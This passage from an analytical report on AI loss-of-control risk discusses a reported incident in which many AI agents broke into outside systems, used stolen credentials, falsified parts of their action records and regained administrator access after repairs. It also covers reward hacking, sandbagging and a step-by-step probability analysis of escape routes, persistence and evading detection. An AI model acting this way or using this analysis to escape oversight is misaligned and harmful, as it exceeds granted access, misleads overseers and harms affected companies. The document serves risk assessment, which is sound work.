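The number of agents also helped. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1% chance of finding a way into a system, there would be about a 99.9% chance that at least one would succeed, and it could then tell the rest. Agents running on the same model are less independent than this, but METR's time horizons measure agents working alone, so they probably still understate what such a group can do.

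METR believes the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some experiments were possible only because agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. But METR says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Agents overwrote each other's work, made confident predictions that turned out wrong and sometimes crashed their own runs. As far as METR could establish, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined.

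The reports don't give the cost of the attack. OpenAI had METR remove details of the agents' budgets, so we can't compare the attack's cost with that of the runs in Zero Energy.

### How far the agents got

| Stage | Outcome in the reports |
|---|---|
| Leaving the test environment | Completed, although the models kept running on OpenAI's computers |
| Entering other systems | Completed at Hugging Face, in another company's cloud workspace and inside OpenAI |
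| Obtaining resources | Partly completed: credentials, storage and some computing, but no reported money |
| Coordinating | Completed, with frequent mistakes |
| Copying weights | No attempt reported |
| Persisting after discovery | Partly completed: agents regained access after repairs, but no activity is reported after OpenAI shut down the models |

The agents' commands reached computers outside the test environment, but the agents themselves did not leave it. OpenAI could still stop every agent by ending its run, and the agent in Anthropic's replication experiment had the same weakness.

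The agents used a customer's workspace at the cloud company Modal and someone else's storage account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name. Neither report says whether any computer the agents reached outside OpenAI could have run a large model.

Neither report describes an agent copying model weights or trying to copy them. This is only modest reassurance, because METR did not investigate how far the agents got into OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI mentions other unsuccessful attacks without listing them. On 19 July, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's internal store, and OpenAI doesn't say whether any of these could have given access to weights. An agent trying only to get a better score would have had little reason to copy weights, so the lack of a reported attempt is little evidence of whether it could have copied them.

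The evidence on persistence is mixed. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, some mistook the errors for maintenance or an overloaded service and waited. Inside OpenAI, however, agents found a new way onto the internet soon after the repairs of early July. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrative control of the shared server.

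OpenAI then stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the research model. Fixing individual weaknesses had not kept the agents out for long, but shutting down the models did. A shutdown would not stop an agent that had a copy running somewhere else.

The agents went unidentified for a week, though they didn't try very hard to hide from people. They often worked around automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to avoid human attention. They also learned to falsify parts of the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small tests of this. The agents meant to fool the scorer, but the same technique could mislead a person or program monitoring an agent.

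### Did an identity check stand in the way?

Neither report mentions a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a document or a face scan. On 10 July, agents tried to open Hugging Face accounts, and OpenAI has not seen evidence that any succeeded. Hugging Face rejected some of their requests as bot traffic, partly because the requests came from an OpenAI server. In AISI's incident later that month, agents did open accounts on ordinary services.

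The failed sign-ups made little difference because the agents already had other people's credentials. One agent chose a particular stolen credential because its owner's account looked more established and so was more likely to get access to a private dataset. A new persona would have taken a long time to build a similar reputation.

A stricter identity check at sign-up would not have prevented this, since the real owners could have passed it before exposing their credentials. Checking a credential shows that it is valid, but not who is using it. Asking for a new face scan before a sensitive action might stop a thief, but it would be impractical for credentials created for software that runs unattended.

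Anyone could post on the board under any name, and on 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another. Agents then began adding cryptographic signatures to important messages. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys for verifying their signatures and had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

### What the reports leave out

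METR investigated events from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later. Its investigation did not cover the earlier behaviour in training, the attacks on OpenAI's systems after 13 July, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. For most of these, the public has only OpenAI's account.

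METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report. METR says the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, which were too long for people to read in full, and some of the attacking agents ran on the same model. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and once failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. The report may therefore make the agents seem more innocent or better coordinated than they were. The break-in is much more certain, because Hugging Face's investigation found matching evidence.

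### A new kind of attack or an unusual accident?

OpenAI calls the incident "the first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". By this account, agents can sustain a long, coordinated attack on a real company without anyone directing them. The incident also provides some of the evidence missing from Zero Energy, which had no human defenders. Hugging Face had people who could respond, yet the agents still spent about two days inside its systems. But we can't infer from one successful attack how often agents would succeed against other companies.

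OpenAI also calls the incident an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The tasks were impossible, the model was unusually persistent, and messages from other agents led it to depart from its instructions. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) in July that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents gave up their own runs to help the others, which is hard to reconcile with a desire to survive. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the instructions and software it uses for customers made attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely.

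The second reading is right that this was a bounded episode. The agents were trying to pass a test, no copy of them is known to have left OpenAI, and people regained control. Its claim that the behaviour was rare is less convincing, because agents had been leaving each other messages since May in training tasks unrelated to hacking, and a different model attacked OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

How common participation in the attack looks also depends on which agents we count. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so at least seven in eight never used the main board. But of the 533 active there during the attack, over 90% joined it. Most agents may have stayed out only because they never found the others. Even a hundredfold reduction in attackers would leave about seven out of 700, and one agent's discovery was enough to give the rest a way in.

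## How quickly the measured limits are changing

Agents are improving so fast that a limit measured today may no longer hold in six months. According to most recent estimates, the length of software and cyber tasks that agents can complete doubles every three to five months. No comparable estimate is possible for identity verification, because no one has published repeated tests of agents against the same check.

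### From horizons to a doubling time

To work out a doubling time D, take the horizons of two models, h1 and h2, and the number of days between their releases:

D = days / log2(h2 / h1)

In METR's table of January 2026, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 has one of 320 minutes. That increase is log2(320/60), or about 2.42 doublings. Anthropic released the two models 273 days apart, so the doubling time D is 273 / 2.42, or about 113 days. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(365/D), or about 9.4, in a year.

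An estimate from two models is poor because an error in either horizon directly affects it. METR instead plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings per day, and D is one divided by the slope.

Fitting a straight line on this scale assumes exponential growth. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than linear growth or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so the good fit doesn't show when growth will stop.

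### Why the published figures disagree

METR's original study in 2025 gave a doubling time of 207 days. Later figures range from less than half of that to somewhat more:

| Series | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original study, models since 2019 | 50% | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| METR, original suite, since 2023 | 50% | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| METR, current suite, since 2023 | 50% | 131 days | 6.9 times |
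| METR, original suite, since 2024 | 50% | 109 days | 10 times |
| METR, current suite, since 2024 | 50% | 89 days | 17 times |
| METR's results as read by AISI, since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks, estimate of November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks since late 2024, estimate of February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

The choice of start date affects the estimated growth rate most. Horizons grew faster after 2023 than before, so a trend line that starts later is steeper, but it also rests on fewer models. METR re-measured only 14 models on the current suite, and its 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, or growth of about five to 11 times a year. METR gives no interval for the 89-day figure, which covers an even shorter period.

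The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its suite, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend steeper. Applying the two-model formula to the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 172 days on the old suite and 151 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

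The measured pace also depends on the success rate used. The 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends over several years, as METR says, but they can diverge widely over a few months. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. Between the two models, METR's corrected figures show the 50% horizon rising from 4.9 to 12 hours, a doubling time of two months, and the 80% horizon rising from 49 to 70 minutes, a doubling time of five months. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

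The 80% series is probably the better guide to recent growth, since the suite has more tasks near the relevant length. Marcus makes a similar point in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, disputing the claim that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's chart. He argues that the same tasks can still measure improvement if the required success rate is 80% or 95%. He also objects that nobody has data at 95% or 99%, so we don't know whether those curves will keep rising.

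AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months if Mythos Preview is excluded and every four months if it is included. Both figures are close to METR's own 131 days. The 89-day figure predates METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered the newest models' 50% horizons most and so should have lengthened the doubling time slightly. About four months is therefore a safer summary than 89 days. Newsroom America attributes the four-month figure to METR's original chart, but the original study found a doubling time of about seven months.

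ErnestScribbler's corrections for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, much less than choosing 2024 instead of 2023 as the starting year did.

### AISI's cyber and software results

AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, separately from its tests on simulated networks. Experts have timed more than a third of these tasks, and AISI relies on expert estimates for the rest. In early 2023, the longest tasks that models could complete in half of attempts took an expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, the longest took an expert over an hour. AISI estimated that this length doubled roughly every eight months and described that doubling time as an upper bound.

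In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon, the length of task that AI agents complete 80% of the time, was doubling every 4.7 months. Part of the change from the earlier estimate may come from the starting point, since the new estimate begins in late 2024, when companies introduced models that reason before they answer. The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so it doesn't depend on one release.

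Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether these results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its tasks can't show which, because the longest takes an expert 12 hours and Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

It did so even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a small fraction of what it allows on its simulated networks. Under this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Without the limit, success rates are now so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps old and new models comparable, but it probably makes growth look slower than it is, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. The later results on simulated networks also suggest rapid progress, though they give no doubling time.

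AISI's software tests show a similar rise, measured by success rate. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, they completed more than 40%. Going from 5% to 40% multiplies the odds of success by about 12.7. If success on AISI's tasks falls with length as steeply as it does for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's, that is very roughly 4.7 doublings of the horizon in some 19 months, or one every four months. The slope used here comes from one model and a different set of tasks, so the result's agreement with METR's trend is only mild support.

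### What has happened since May 2026

METR's series on its January suite effectively ended with Mythos Preview. METR (2026) tried to extend it to GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one tactic, the model hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the task's secret tests. The resulting estimates range from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, which is too wide to give a meaningful growth rate. Compared with Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, the lowest estimate would mean no growth and the highest a doubling every month.

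The Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's November data, the company's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch itself estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4 points a year.

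That is close to METR's trend, partly because the rule is based on models that METR had measured. The index adds later data, which contain no sign of a slowdown, but the rule may not hold for models beyond METR's range.

There is evidence of a sharper acceleration at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR staff examined the company's internal data between August and October. They concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the increase was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

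The finding doesn't justify halving the four-month doubling time. It concerns one company, and Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. OpenAI's index, by comparison, has risen only 17% faster than Epoch's longer-run rate. Outsiders also can't verify the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

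Whether the acceleration will last depends partly on its cause. METR very tentatively attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, and is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the explanation. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. If METR is right, better models could help produce the next ones sooner, but if spending is the main cause, the pace depends on companies continuing to spend more. METR saw no serious obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but says it has no confidence in that conclusion.

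Models do better on tasks that a program can check than on those that need judgement. Newsroom America's account of METR's November update suggests this is because companies improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is much harder to do when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Growth rates on software tasks may therefore overstate progress in abilities such as staying undetected, where training offers few clear successes to reward.

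### Slower growth on OpenAI's own research

Naam bases his case for slower change on records of agents at work inside AI companies. In September, he looked at OpenAI's first set of figures, for January to July 2026, and by his reading the 80% horizon stayed near 15 minutes. After the November update, he adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools and put it at about 16 minutes. He also found a horizon of about nine minutes at Google.

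Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam accepts that an expert who knows a project may work up to ten times as fast as the newcomers METR times. Even after a tenfold adjustment, the extrapolations would still be three or four times as long. A fixed gap would not affect the doubling time, but Naam argues that the gap is widening.

According to OpenAI's own summary of the same work, however, its agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

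The two accounts are compatible. Suppose we treat the tasks in each group as having the length at its middle on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draw METR's type of curve through the two success rates for each month:

| Month | Estimated 50% horizon | Estimated 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slightly slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months. Agents became much better at long tasks they had usually failed, but barely more reliable on short ones.

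The 80% values are extrapolations from just two points, both for much longer tasks, so they could easily be wrong. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. If they began giving agents harder work of the same length, the figures would understate the progress. Still, the result agrees with Naam's estimate and, at least for real work, casts doubt on METR's expectation that horizons at different success rates will rise together.

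An escaping agent with only one attempt would therefore have gained much less over those months than one that could keep trying.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Experts and people with strong forecasting records, surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, gave median forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR published a value of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The forecasts were close to the old trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months. Starting from GPT-5.2's 66 minutes in December 2025, that trend would lead to about 3.6 hours a year later, while doubling every four months would lead to almost nine.

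The forecasters were probably too cautious, but the 95% interval for Mythos Preview's measured horizon is 1.6 to 6.7 hours, so its true horizon could be well below their median forecasts.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the 50% horizon at the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher to allow for faster growth. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. In May, Mythos Preview passed her 20th percentile with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's January suite is unreliable at 24 hours, so it can't show whether any later model passed her median.

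Other forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, included a curve on which the time horizon doubles faster and faster. That August, tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in *tdko's Shortform*. Another forum user pointed out that the curve reached four hours by the end of the year, and doubted that any model released in 2025 would get there. He was right, since GPT-5.2 reached only 66 minutes. Mythos Preview also fell short the following April, although Naam rounds its horizon up to four hours. The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts.

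So far, the 80% horizon has grown faster than the seven-month trend but more slowly than the scenario's accelerating curve. There is no such trend to extrapolate when forecasting a single achievement. For example, two models released in 2026 broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, although AISI had expected that none would.

### No trend for identity verification

We can't apply any of these rates to identity verification. Calculating a rate for it would require scores on the same test from at least two dates, but AISI's know-your-customer (KYC) task has only one published round of results, the failures of April 2025. If a second round also produced only failures, we still couldn't calculate a doubling time, because both scores would be zero. Growing numbers of fraud reports don't give us a rate either, since they may reflect more attempts rather than a higher chance of success.

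A pass-or-fail limit can also disappear with a single new model. Success on AISI's hardest network, for example, stayed at zero through GPT-5.6 Sol and then jumped to 100% with GPT-6 Astra. METR's horizons rise fairly smoothly because they combine 228 tasks, and each new model succeeds at a few more of them.

Steady improvement in the parts of a check can have the same effect. Suppose a check has five layers and an agent passes or fails each one independently. If it has a 50% chance at each layer, it passes the whole check about 3% of the time. At 80% per layer it passes 33% of the time, and at 95% it passes 77% of the time. Someone who recorded only whether the agent opened an account would see a success rate near zero for a long time, then a rapid rise.

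The limit can also move for reasons that have little to do with the agent. A new image generator may become available to every agent at once, or someone may discover a flaw in software that many services share. A bank could also make its check harder by requiring a passport's chip or a database search, and an agent that passed last week would fail today. The failures of April 2025 are therefore no basis for predicting when an agent will pass such a check, or for assuming that none could pass one now.

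## Whether a full loss-of-control sequence is feasible

Agents have completed some version of most stages of an escape, but nobody has reported a single agent completing all of them in a row. The table gives the best published result for each stage. It splits the second stage, obtaining money or computing power, into the routes agents have tried.

| Stage | Best result | Conditions | What was left out |
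|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrative control of a protected research network in 12 of 12 runs | Simulation with no human defenders, a start inside the network and some protections off | Finding the weights and moving them out |
| Pay through a verified account | No model passed AISI's identity check | Models from early 2025 or before, and a simple check of two pictures | Every later model |
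| Open accounts without verification | GPT-5.6 Sol registered with six internet services | Live internet, July 2026 | Failed attempts, and payment for computers |
| Take over computers | OpenAI's agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers | Hundreds of agents sharing what they found | Whether those servers could run a large model |
| Install a working copy | Agents in Palisade's test succeeded 81% of the time | Planted security flaws, and probably another model's weights | Real, monitored networks |
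| Keep access | Agents regained control of an OpenAI server after repairs | The models still ran on OpenAI's computers | Surviving a shutdown of the model |
| Stay undetected | OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents | The agents hardly tried to hide from people | A defender who was looking for them |

Different agents achieved these results, so together they don't show that any one agent could escape. GPT-6.2 Astra, which did best against the protected network, appears in no other row. The last two rows come from an accident, in which nobody set the difficulty or counted the failures. An agent that does well at a stage from a prepared starting point might also do badly when it has to start from where the previous stage ended.

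### The inability argument

The case that current agents can't escape usually has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A loss-of-control sequence requires success at every stage.
2. Current agents fail at one or more stages, such as identity verification or persistence.
3. Current agents therefore cannot complete the sequence.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. The argument is attractive because it needs only one well-established failure, however well the agent does elsewhere. In terms of probability, the chance of completing the whole sequence can't be higher than the chance of completing the hardest stage:

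P(all stages) ≤ min(p1, p2, …, pn)

An agent that always succeeds at four stages and has a 2% chance at the fifth has at most a 2% chance of completing all five. An evaluator can set this limit without knowing how the stages affect one another.

In RepliBench, the AI Security Institute concluded only that a model lacking one of the abilities "likely can't autonomously replicate". Both premises have exceptions.

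### Does an escape need every stage?

Fault trees, like the one behind RepliBench, join causes in two ways. An AND junction needs every cause, while an OR junction needs only one. An escaping agent needs a model, a computer and a way of staying on that computer, so those three meet at an AND junction. The ways of getting the computer meet at an OR junction, because the agent could rent it, hijack it or persuade someone to provide it. Defenders have to close every route to block an OR junction.

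Suppose an agent has four routes to a computer and a 20% chance of success with each. If the routes are independent, its chance of getting a computer is 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%. A perfect identity check that closed one route would lower this only to 1 − 0.8^3, or 49%.

An agent that steals computing power avoids the identity check. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials and a stranger's cloud workspace. But stealing computing power makes it harder for an agent to persist and stay undetected, because the owner can take the computer back and may notice that someone else is using it.

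A willing person can also get an agent past the check, and the AI Security Institute limited its conclusion about the failed identity task to models "without human enablers". The helper could be a criminal partner, a paid stranger or someone who believed a false story. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that people who become emotionally attached to AI systems may also want to free them from restrictions on ethical grounds. Nobody knows how common such people are or whether they could direct a future system to do this. Relying on a helper is also risky for the agent, because the helper can change their mind or talk to the police.

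The first stage is optional too, since an agent built on an open-weight model has no weights to steal.

An agent might not even have to leave its developer's computers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers rogue deployments, METR's term for sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Agents that start one on their developer's computers don't need to rent anything or prove who they are, and they may never need to move the weights. But they depend on machines that the company can switch off.

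All of these routes require the AI to persist, because under the Safety Report's definition, people haven't lost control if they can find a copy and easily delete it. Secrecy isn't necessary, since a network of copies on neglected devices could be public knowledge and still be too expensive to remove.

The first premise is therefore false for identity verification and true for persistence. Failures at identity checks are evidence that agents can't use some escape routes, but an argument that they can't escape at all has to rest mainly on persistence.

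### Do agents still fail at a stage?

The evidence on identity verification is also old. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that current models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing identity checks to get access to cloud computing. The replication results they show are from AISI and cover Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a year old when they wrote, and its 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks was one hour, compared with at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

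This part of the second premise is unknown for current agents, because neither a longer time horizon on software tasks nor the old failures show whether these agents can pass an identity check.

The same report's judgement about long tasks has become outdated faster. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents reliably fail on longer tasks, lose track of their progress and often can't adapt to unexpected obstacles. By June, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents were completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and Epoch AI, agents have to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. They completed some tasks that would take people weeks. In July, OpenAI's agents kept an attack going for days by passing work to one another, although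 they often got in each other's way.

Tests can also miss a model's best performance, for example because the scaffold is poor or the model refuses the task. A model could deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. In experiments, some models have scored lower after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. Using small models, AISI found that monitors reading a model's output were worse at detecting sandbagging on harder tasks.

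Other flaws in the tests make agents look more capable than they are. AISI simulated many of the outside services in RepliBench, and nobody defended the network in Zero Energy. Some of the apparent successes on METR's longest tasks came from cheating.

An ordinary precaution can also stop an attack that would have succeeded in a simplified test. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, which protects industrial systems, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that an AI system directed the attacker towards the network that controls the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. The simulated devices in Anthropic's replication experiment,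 by contrast, had no password protection.

These errors go in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The main problem with the identity verification results is their age, so agents are probably better at it than the published scores suggest. The main problem with the persistence and concealment results is that the tests had no opponent, so published successes probably overstate what an agent could do.

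METR's work inside AI companies is the best evidence for the second premise. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of an adversary than on engineering work. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

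METR's assessment is much better support than the failed identity checks, because it covers newer models and the one stage that every route includes. However, METR made it before GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, and expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to remove in the following months.

METR's conclusion also depends on the company looking for the agents. If a company lets a test continue after a security alert, as happened at OpenAI in June, the agents get time they wouldn't have during an active investigation.

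METR's conclusion also does not apply directly to copies on other people's computers. An agent that could not survive for a day on its developer's computers might survive for months on a neglected device, though with far less computing power.

The second premise was therefore probably true in early 2026 for an agent that a company was trying to stop. It is less certain for later models, or when nobody is watching the agent. The argument supports the conclusion that agents were unlikely to withstand a determined response, but not the stronger conclusion that they cannot escape.

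### Multiplying the stages

If no stage is impossible, we need to know how likely an agent is to complete them all. The simplest estimate is the product of its success rates at each stage. By this estimate, an agent with a 90% chance of success at each of ten stages would complete all ten 35% of the time (0.9^10), so it would usually fail to escape despite rarely failing at any one stage. At 80% per stage, it would complete all ten 11% of the time.

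Repeated attempts can reverse that conclusion. An agent with a 60% chance of success at one stage has a 94% chance (1 − 0.4^3) of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. If all ten stages had a 60% success rate, an agent would complete the sequence 0.6% of the time with one attempt at each stage and 52% of the time with three.

An agent, or a group of agents, could also repeat the whole sequence. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of producing at least one escape.

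All of these calculations assume independence, and the repeated attempts also assume that failure has no consequences. The results change considerably without those assumptions:

| Calculation | Result if independent | Different assumption | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten stages at 90% | 35% | The same attempts succeed at every stage | 90% |
| Ten stages at 80% | 11% | The same attempts succeed at every stage | 80% |
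| Three attempts at a 60% stage | 94% | The agent can either always do this stage or never do it | 60% |
| 100 attempts at a 1% sequence | 63% | Each failure has a 10% chance of ending all further attempts | 9% |

#### Stages that succeed or fail together

A 90% success rate at each of ten stages is compatible with any overall success rate from 0% to 90%, depending on how much the successes at different stages overlap. They may overlap because a capable agent will tend to do well at several stages. The overall rate is 90% if the same 90% of attempts succeed at every stage, but it falls to zero if a different 10% of attempts fail at each stage, because every attempt then fails at some point.

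A method that helps with one stage can make another harder. For example, hijacking many computers quickly may give an agent enough computing power but make it easier to detect.

To calculate the overall rate correctly, we need the chance of succeeding at each stage after succeeding at the earlier ones:

P(all stages) = P(first) × P(second, given first) × P(third, given first two) × …

The success rates in the replication test that Jack Clark described are of this kind, so multiplying them gives the actual overall rate of about 37%. RepliBench's scores can't be multiplied this way because AISI tested each ability separately.

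The number of stages is also partly arbitrary. If we split a 90% stage into two equally difficult halves, each half has a success rate of about 95%, and the chance of completing both is still 90%. But splitting five stages into ten while keeping the success rate of each at 90% lowers the estimated chance of escape from 59% to 35%, with no new evidence about the agent.

#### Attempts that repeat the same failure

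Retrying doesn't help an agent with a task it can never do. If a 60% success rate means that an agent can break into 60% of networks and never into the others, two more attempts on the same network leave its chance at 60%. The all-or-nothing results for Zero Energy fit this pattern, so giving GPT-5.6 Sol more attempts would probably have raised the success rate much less than using a better model would have.

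For the sequence with a 1% chance, the number of targets matters more than the number of attempts. Suppose one target in 100 has a weakness the agent can always exploit, and the others have none. An agent that attacks one randomly chosen target 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. If it attacks 100 targets chosen independently, its chance rises to 63%. This is one reason large numbers of poorly protected computers make an escape more likely, even if most organisations have good security.

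#### Failures that alert a defender

A failed attempt may lead someone to shut the agent down, repair the weakness or warn others. Let s be the chance that one attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt ends the whole effort. The agent gets another attempt only if it fails without ending the effort, which happens with probability (1 − s)(1 − d). Even with no limit on the number of attempts, the chance that it ever succeeds is:

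P(eventual success) = s / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − d))

With s at 1% and d at 10%, this is 0.01 / 0.109, or about 9%. The agent makes only about nine attempts on average before it succeeds or has to stop, so allowing it 100 hardly helps. With d at 50%, its chance is about 2%, only slightly above the 1% chance from a single attempt.

Detection matters less when an agent is likely to succeed on each attempt. If half of all failures end the effort, an agent with a 60% chance of success per attempt and up to three attempts still succeeds 74% of the time. Monitoring that reacts to failed attempts therefore works best when strong defences make most attempts fail.

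The value of d also depends on who notices a failed attack. A failure on one household's device may alert nobody, while a failure inside an AI company could end every agent's run at once. Gaudette told senators that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff, money and visibility to monitor their networks effectively. He asked Congress to modernise the rules for sharing information about attacks, which could raise d by helping others protect themselves after one victim discovers an attack.

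We don't have a measured value of s or d for a complete escape. The calculations show which measurements would matter, but they don't give a probability that a current agent could escape.

### What AISI, the Safety Report and METR concluded

The judgement by AISI that models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions rests on results up to the third quarter of 2025.

Bengio and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about loss of control as a whole in February 2026. They wrote that AI systems would have to combine several abilities over a long period in real environments, and that this was "beyond current systems". The abilities they list include replication, autonomous action, deception, persuasion and detecting when someone is testing the system. They describe one laboratory study in which a model copied what it believed to be its own weights to new servers, but they see a large gap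 between such demonstrations and robust persistence.

The report also describes wide disagreement among experts about which combination of abilities would be enough for loss of control and how likely it is. Some consider it implausible because they expect that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour or that AI systems will never become capable enough. The report's conclusion about current systems is therefore firmer than any of its conclusions about future ones.

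Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, was more worried about the direction of change. He said at the report's launch that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and that AI was still advancing much faster than efforts to manage its risks, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

METR's May 2026 assessment sounds more alarming than the Safety Report but doesn't contradict it. METR asked whether agents could start running without permission inside a company, which is much easier than staying beyond human control. METR also considered a question closer to loss of control, and agreed with the Safety Report that agents could not yet keep running against a determined effort to stop them.

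METR had access to internal models, their unedited reasoning and other confidential information, so its conclusion is better informed than one based on public tests. But the companies took part voluntarily. Each could remove confidential details, and could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its information. METR acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. It stands by its conclusions and says no removed information was important to them except where the report notes otherwise, but outsiders can't check this.

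In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the part of Anthropic's August report on the dangers of AI systems that automate AI research. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review is only indirect evidence about escape, because it concerns a different danger and doesn't cover models developed after July.

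### What an escape needs besides ability

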